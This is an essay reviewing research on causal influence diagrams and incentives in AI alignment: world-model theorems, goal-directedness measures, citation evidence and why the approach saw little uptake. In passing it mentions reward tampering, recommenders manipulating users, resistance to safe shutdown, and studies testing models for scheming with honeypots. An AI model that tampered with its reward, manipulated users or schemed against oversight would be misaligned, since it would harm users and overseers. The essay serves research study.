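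A predictive model of this kind is causal in that it gives the effects of the agent's own actions, but it may not show how variables within a state of the environment affect one another. Suppose each state includes the air pressure and the barometer reading. An agent may know exactly how likely each combination is after each of its actions, and use this to pursue any goal. These probabilities don't show whether the pressure moves the needle or the reverse, and the agent doesn't need to know unless someone interferes with the needle. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

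Designers face the same difficulty with the two models of D, W and U, because no policy distinguishes them. A general agent may therefore have a complete predictive model without the arrows that the incentive tests require. Work on these theorems continued in 2026 with *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* and *What Capable Agents Must Know*, which deals with decisions under uncertainty.

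### Getting the model out

Richens and Everitt hope the theorems will help designers. Methods such as path-specific objectives need a causal model, which is hard to build, but a capable agent might already contain one.

Carey doubts that this will help much with present systems. They aren't general enough to respond well to every change in their surroundings, so they don't always have a causal model to extract. When they do have causal knowledge, it may be spread over thousands or millions of weights, where designers can't easily read or alter it. If designers rebuild a system with such knowledge, it may also perform worse than the original. Carey recommends testing whether advanced systems have causal models, as researchers have done with networks that play chess and Othello. The Othello network had learned to predict legal moves. When researchers changed its internal representation of the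 board, its predictions changed to match, even for positions outside its training data.

The proofs recover the model from behaviour, so the weights don't have to be examined. But the 2024 procedure still faces the problem of choosing variables, because the observer must know which ones are relevant. It also faces Turner's objection, because the observer must know the agent's utility function. Suppose the sailing program learned to be more cautious than its designers intended and sails only if the chance of a storm is below 60%. It will then switch at q = 0.8. An observer who still believes the threshold is 75% will solve 0.8s + 0.2 = 0.75 and conclude that pushing the needle brings a storm with probability 0.69, when the true figure is 0.5.

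Richens and colleagues compare three methods, each of which works out one of a model, a goal and a policy from the other two. Planning finds the policy, *inverse reinforcement learning* infers the goal, and their own method infers the model. But someone studying an unfamiliar trained system may have only its policy. Decision theorists such as Leonard Savage showed that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if it had both beliefs and a utility function. These beliefs need not be true, however, and Richens and colleagues note that one may be able to assign them even to an agent that acts at random.

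### Measuring goal-directedness

One response is to propose a goal and measure how well it explains what the system does. In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues, building on Dennett, defined a decision in a causal model as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis that it optimises that function predicts it well. The measure is a matter of degree, unlike the definition of an agent in *Discovering Agents*. Take a mouse that has to choose between left and right, with the cheese usually on the right. If it picks a side at random, the hypothesis that it wants cheese predicts no better than a coin toss, and the mouse scores 0. If it always goes right, the score is 1 bit, the most that a choice between two options allows. If it goes right 90% of the time, the best prediction is 0.9 for right, and the average gain over a coin toss is

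0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure is objective. Some of their objections are technical. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. If there are two mice and each one's best move depends on the other's, the analysis becomes a game, and the work of solving it can grow exponentially with the number of options.

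Rajcic and Søgaard's main objection is that goals have no natural level of detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may or may not still go if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. A person may want to win a tennis match, or to win it in under an hour. But a measure needs one exact utility function, and someone has to choose it. They conclude that the score describes how well a formal model fits a system.

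MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this, because on Dennett's view having a goal just means fitting such a model well. An experimenter can also answer many of the questions about the mouse by swapping the cheese or delaying the meal, just as moving the coin separated the two goals in CoinRun. But no set of experiments will cover every possible refinement of a goal, and the differences that matter for safety may be in situations that nobody has tried.

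Low scores are also ambiguous, since a system may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. Everitt and colleagues addressed this in a 2025 study of language models. They measured a model's ability in the skills a task requires, calculated the score those skills would allow, and compared it with the model's actual score. If a model's skills would allow a score of 80 and it gets 60, it is not using all its ability on the task. They found that goal-directedness measured this way differs from plain performance and carries over from one task to another.

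*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

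The model had more trouble with keys. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. On another grid with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67% of the time. A diagram whose only utility is reaching the goal square would not predict this. The model may have learned from games or stories that keys are worth having, which would be a mild case of the mismatch Turner described. It may also have misjudged whether it needed the key.

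Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several steps long. After the model had reasoned in text, its activations contained less information about the layout and more about the next move. The model's actions mostly agreed with the recovered maps, so some moves that look irrational on the real grid may make sense on the grid as the model represents it. This evidence is weaker than that from the Othello experiment because it comes only from probes. A stronger test would be to change the map inside the model and see whether it moves toward the new goal.

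## Did causal models change what alignment researchers worked on?

A researcher who reads about causal influence diagrams can mention them in passing, use them to state a problem or prove a theorem, or change an experiment or a training method because of them. A mention takes a sentence, while a new training method may take months of work. If the people who developed a theory run all the experiments based on it, the theory is usable but may not have changed anyone else's plans.

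### Counting citations and votes

Two papers from 2021 can be compared by citations. The reward tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues had 50 in April 2026, according to Scopus, a database of academic publications. The paper in which Geiger and colleagues tested neural networks against algorithms had 175 by June 2025, according to Paperguide, a tool for finding research papers.

Interpretability researchers probably cited Geiger and colleagues more often than safety researchers cited Everitt and colleagues, since the gap is large and the higher count is ten months older. But the ratio could be well below 3.5 to 1, because the two services cover different publications. Scopus mostly indexes journals, books and conference proceedings, so it misses many of the preprints and forum posts in which alignment researchers publish. It may also miss citations of the 2019 version of the reward tampering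 paper.

Garrabrant's factored sets attracted most of their attention on LessWrong, a forum where readers vote posts up or down. Its *Finite Factored Sets* page lists Garrabrant's 2021 talk with 157 points and 97 comments, and Magdalena Wache's 2022 illustrated introduction with 189 points and 35 comments. Posts that developed the theory further got fewer of both. The post on conditional orthogonality got 29 points and 2 comments, the one on counterfactability 40 points and 5 comments, and a set of worked toy examples 58 points and 1 comment. The talk and Wache's introduction drew 132 of the 140 comments on these five posts, which suggests that readers were more interested in understanding the theory than in discussing what to do with it.

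### What later papers did with the diagrams

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a framework for long-running personal AI agents, mentions *Agent Incentives* in passing. It credits Everitt and colleagues with separating response incentives from instrumental control incentives, but sets their analysis aside as "descriptive". Their analysis uses a graph to identify the incentives a system already has, while the new framework is meant to install incentives in a running system and measure whether they change what it does. The framework measures this by *elasticity*, the economists' term for how strongly one quantity responds to another, which gives the strength of an incentive, as the path tests do not. An incentive that plays no part in the agent's decision has an elasticity of zero, even if its designers label it one.

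Other researchers have used the diagrams to describe their own problems. By 2021, Koen Holtman was using them to design whole agents. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to state the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that its overseers cannot check. The diagrams suit this problem because the system and its overseer see different things, and an arrow into a decision shows what the decision-maker can see.

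The theorem that robust agents must learn a causal model has also attracted outsiders. The 2024 version covered only tasks in which the agent's decision does not change anything else that matters, which was its most important gap for the study of incentives. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed that restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their example is a factory robot that moves around, handles tools and transforms products. They also give an algorithm that recovers causal knowledge from an agent's optimal policies and can use anything the observer already knows about the causes involved.

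Benthall and Lujan extended the diagrams to agents with limited memory, mainly for use in economics. They say economists have been slow to adopt Pearl's graphs. Their review of the diagrams' uses in AI safety covers reward tampering, proxies for protected groups, recommenders that polarise their users, and definitions of honesty, deception and manipulation. Most of these examples come from the incentives group's papers.

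The clearest case of causal models changing a method outside the group is *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), which uses causal influence diagrams to prompt agents built on language models. Korean government grants tied to the university KAIST funded the work, and nobody from the group appears in the acknowledgements. The paper cites the group's work on incentives, deception and world models, and PyCID, the group's software for analysing diagrams.

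This reverses the original use of the diagrams. In 2019, a designer was supposed to use the diagram to prove something about a system before building it. Here, the diagram helps steer an agent while it works. A proof that a path is missing no longer offers protection, because a language model may ignore its prompt. But the diagram doesn't have to be complete to be useful. It may only need to draw the agent's attention to a consequence the agent would otherwise overlook.

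These papers show that each kind of use exists, but there are too few of them to show how common each kind is.

### The group's own work

The Causal Incentives Working Group lists 20 papers from 2019 to 2024 on its website, including two that *Agent Incentives* superseded. At least four tested trained systems: those on overrides, path-specific objectives, deception and intention. Most of the others developed the theory. One showed that a system can have an incentive to make unfair predictions even when its training labels are completely fair. Another used mechanism variables to define rival decision theories, and a third extended the diagrams to players who forget what they knew.

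Both prizes on the list went to theoretical work. The paper on forgetful players won a best paper award in 2023, and the causal world model paper received an honourable mention at a leading machine learning conference in 2024. So the group had some academic success, even if few engineers were using its results.

In the last chapter of the 2024 thesis, Carey asked why "only a handful of follow-on works" had tried to use incentive concepts in practical experiments. The chapter names Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's test of path-specific objectives on a simulated recommender and Ward and colleagues' test of intention in language models, both of which are on the group's own list. It also names a few proposals by other researchers. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2023) and Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin (2022) suggested using instrumental control incentives to describe or measure manipulation, and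 Lee Sharkey and colleagues (2024) suggested that safety auditors use incentive concepts.

Carey, a co-founder of the group, rates the application of this research to the design of safe AI as a partial success so far. This assessment is more believable because Carey had reason to judge the work generously.

Carey's main reason is that designers seldom know enough to apply the tests. They can stop a recommender from manipulating its users without having a complete causal model, but they need to know either how the system represents the manipulation, so that they can train it to ignore that effect, or how users' tastes would develop without manipulation, so that they can train it to serve those tastes. Most advanced systems don't use an explicit causal model that a designer could inspect, and data on how tastes develop may be expensive to collect.

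Carey's other main reason is that the tests show whether an incentive can exist but not how strong it is. Carey ran into this limit while working on safe shutdown. Safety there depends on exactly how the system and the person respond to each other, not just on whether the person's instructions have some effect on the system.

Carey therefore advises researchers to start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts and then looking for applications. Suppose the problem is to get AI systems to explain their decisions. Researchers could use response incentives to identify which observations would change an optimal system's decision if altered. For a full answer, they would also need to find out how much each observation matters and whether the system can report its reasons at all. The second question has little to do with incentives.

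### What other alignment researchers thought

Some of these complaints were already familiar in 2021, when the causal approach came up in an online Q&A with Paul Christiano. A member of the group replied to three criticisms there and largely agreed with all of them.

One criticism was that nobody could realistically remove every incentive for control. The member accepted this and described a more modest goal. For particular variables, such as a shutdown button or a person's values, the group would try to prove either that designers can remove the incentive or that they cannot under realistic assumptions. A proof of impossibility would also be useful, as a reason to put more effort into systems that learn what people want.

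Another criticism was that safety often depends on whether a particular action leads to a particular result, which is more specific than whether a decision affects a variable. The third was that a system can have reason to influence a variable that does not contribute to its reward. The member said the group was starting to study such cases as "side-effect incentives". Carey's impact incentives, which cover side effects, appeared in the thesis three years later.

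The member also conceded that the group had not done much on safety itself in the previous year, partly because its projects had to fit into people's doctorates, and expected the same constraint in the year ahead. The group then worked on both variables the member had named. In 2022 it published a paper on path-specific objectives, which are meant to protect people's preferences, among other things, and in 2023 it published one setting out its conditions for safe shutdown. Neither paper settled whether designers can remove the incentives in a realistic system, but the later work matches the criticisms closely enough to suggest that the group took them seriously.

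In a later forum discussion of safety teams at large AI companies, one participant strongly praised the incentives group but doubted that the teams overall were doing enough to make a much more capable AI safe. The participant also worried that the teams' findings would give other researchers ideas for increasing capabilities. These criticisms were aimed mainly at interpretability work. The participant thought that good alignment theory should work on today's neural networks, and named the group's work as one of three lines of theory that had at least partly achieved this.

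Another participant in the discussion was more pessimistic about alignment theory in general. They argued that most machine learning theory fails even though theorists can test it on real networks, and that alignment theorists have no superhuman system on which to test theirs. This objection is weaker against the incentives group than against much other alignment theory, because Langlois and Everitt tested their predictions about overrides by training four algorithms, and the predictions held.

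### Where the researchers went

In 2022 DeepMind still presented causal diagrams as part of its work on safe artificial general intelligence. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) introduced the diagrams to the company's readers as a way to reason about agents' incentives. They offered their new definition of an agent as a guide to drawing the diagrams correctly.

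Several of the researchers involved have since changed topics. Victoria Krakovna co-wrote the reward tampering paper and the 2019 comparison of plans for safe AI. In a profile for MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, Krakovna reports working on deceptive alignment and on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy. This work includes testing how likely models are to scheme and building *honeypots*, situations that tempt a model to misbehave when doing so seems safe. The profile lists power-seeking incentives and side effects as past research.

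Zachary Kenton led *Discovering Agents*. The next paper listed on his ML Anthology page, from 2024, is about weaker language models judging stronger ones. Sebastian Farquhar moved from path-specific objectives to MONA, which makes only minor use of causal diagrams.

Everitt stayed closer to the original subject but asked different questions. The online bibliography *Tom Everitt* lists five papers from 2025. One is the journal version of Carey's work on responsiveness, control and impact. The others cover world models, the limits of predicting agents from their behaviour, the goal-directedness of language models, and an overall approach to technical safety. Jonathan Richens, who wrote the causal world model paper with Everitt, co-wrote the papers on world models and on predicting agents. ML Anthology's *Richens, Jonathan* page also lists a 2025 paper he wrote with David Abel and others on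 plasticity and empowerment.

Some researchers left causal diagrams for direct tests of language models. Others kept the mathematics but shifted from studying what an agent has an incentive to do to studying what a capable agent must know and how much an observer can learn from watching it. The work on world models spread further than one might expect given its technical difficulty. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains the theorem to readers interested in agent foundations, the field in which Garrabrant and Demski work. Many people in that field had doubts about Pearl's graphs.

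None of this shows that anyone gave up causal models because the models had failed. Researchers change topics for many reasons. For example, a laboratory that releases language models to the public needs people to test them.

### Influence through vocabulary

In a comment on Kenton's forum post about *Discovering Agents*, Everitt wrote that the main value of the work on influence diagrams is "conceptual clarification". In Everitt's view, influence, response, incentives and agency are all causal ideas, and the aim is to work out how they relate to one another and what follows. Everitt does not think practical experiments are the right measure of this work, and called it "almost irrelevant" whether practical algorithms for causal inference exist.

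If Everitt is right, citation counts will leave out much of the influence. A researcher may learn from the group to separate a system's goals from its side effects, then use that distinction for years without citing the group.

There is some evidence for this kind of influence. The forum post *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* compares the reward tampering paper with a rival account of how a system can interfere with the process that teaches it what to value. In the rival account, a separate variable determines which reward function is correct, given the whole history of the system's actions and observations. The post redraws this account as a causal graph, so readers can see what the reward depends on in each theory and whether the system can affect it. The diagrams helped the post's writer, who was outside the group, compare two theories that used different notation.

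The dispute with Armstrong and Gorman over the repaired recommender is an even better example, because it led the group to rename one concept, and Carey later defined another. Both sides also came to understand better what the original theorem did not guarantee.

But this kind of influence is hard to measure and easy to exaggerate. "Incentive" is an ordinary word, and people discussed instrumental goals in AI long before 2019, so counting how often either term appears is not enough. A paper can also use the group's terms without relying on them. *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, for example, uses them correctly for a sentence and then builds its framework without them. Research decisions that depended on the group's distinctions would be stronger evidence. Farquhar and colleagues' recommender is one example, since they designed its objective to remove one kind of incentive while leaving another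 in place, but they belonged to the group. *Causal Influence Prompting* is also an example, in a looser sense, and its researchers were apparently outside the group.

### Why so few people used them

The rise of language models is an obvious explanation. The early diagrams describe a system that maximises a reward someone has specified, whereas a language model first learns to predict text, and nobody writes down the goals it will develop. Researchers also had urgent new questions about models that millions of people were using. The careers of Krakovna and Kenton fit this explanation.

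The timing fits less well, because the group's member conceded in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, that the group was doing little on safety. Language models also did not make the diagrams useless. Companies now also train these models by reinforcement learning, and the resulting tampering and exploits are the kind of problem the diagrams were built to describe. Language models probably drew attention away from a method that did not yet have many users.

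The difficulty of learning the causal graph is a better explanation, and the one Carey stresses. It also accounts for the contrast with interpretability. Someone who patches activations in a neural network already has the complete causal graph, because engineers built the network, and can run thousands of interventions in an afternoon. Someone who wants to analyse a recommender has to find out how posts change people. Both groups used Pearl's mathematics, but the interpretability researchers could test their claims far more easily. Interpretability also had more researchers and more obvious uses, so knowing the graph may not explain the whole contrast.

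Academic incentives also influenced what researchers worked on. In their 2021 progress report, Everitt, Carey and colleagues promised a journal paper that would greatly expand the theory of diagrams with several agents. Doctoral students need projects they can finish and publish, and proving a theorem about graphs is safer than running an experiment on a company's recommender system.

One of the three papers in Carey's thesis shows where this can lead. Written with Sanghack Lee and Robin Evans, it asks when an observation is worth having if there are several decisions. One of its models works like this game, retold here with cards:

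1. Someone tosses a coin to select one of two face-down cards, each equally likely to be red or black.
2. Alice sees the coin and both cards, and tells Bob one colour.
3. Bob names a card and guesses its colour. A correct guess earns the pair 10.
4. Bob also sees a report of the coin that is right 99% of the time. Naming the card in the report earns 1 more.

If Bob can see the coin, the best plan is for Alice to tell him the colour of the selected card and for Bob to name that card, which earns 10 + 0.99 = 10.99 on average. If he can't see it, he does best to trust the report. When the report is wrong, he guesses the colour correctly only half the time, so the pair earns 9.95 + 1 = 10.95 on average. Seeing the coin raises their average earnings by 0.04. But in a larger version with two more decisions, the players can encode the coin's result in those decisions. Bob can then work out the result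 without seeing the coin, so seeing it no longer helps.

The paper proves that observations can be valuable in a large class of graphs, and explains why such codes prevent the proof from extending to the rest. Carey describes a complete solution as "at least mildly relevant" to causal approaches to AI safety. The mathematics is good, but a safety team with a deadline would have little reason to read the paper.

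The notation may also have kept people away. One forum reader had meant to read the causal world model paper for some time but could not get through the group's formalism, and also thought the theorem's assumptions looked limiting. That is only one reader, but an illustrated summary also exists, which suggests that others had the same trouble.

There is much less evidence that philosophical doubts discouraged anyone. The criticisms in the 2021 exchange were all about usefulness: which incentives the method covers, how precise its answers are and whether designers could act on them. Nobody had to take a position on what causation is. The group's website recommends three books on causality, all written or co-written by Pearl and none by a philosopher who criticises the interventionist account.

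Carey's chapter comes closest to a philosophical objection in discussing the problem of cross-world counterfactuals, which Carey took from statisticians, but the concern is still practical. Carey points out that a capable agent has little reason to learn the answers to questions about situations that cannot happen, so designers could not expect to extract those answers from it. Carey kept the diagrams but asked for definitions that researchers can test more easily.
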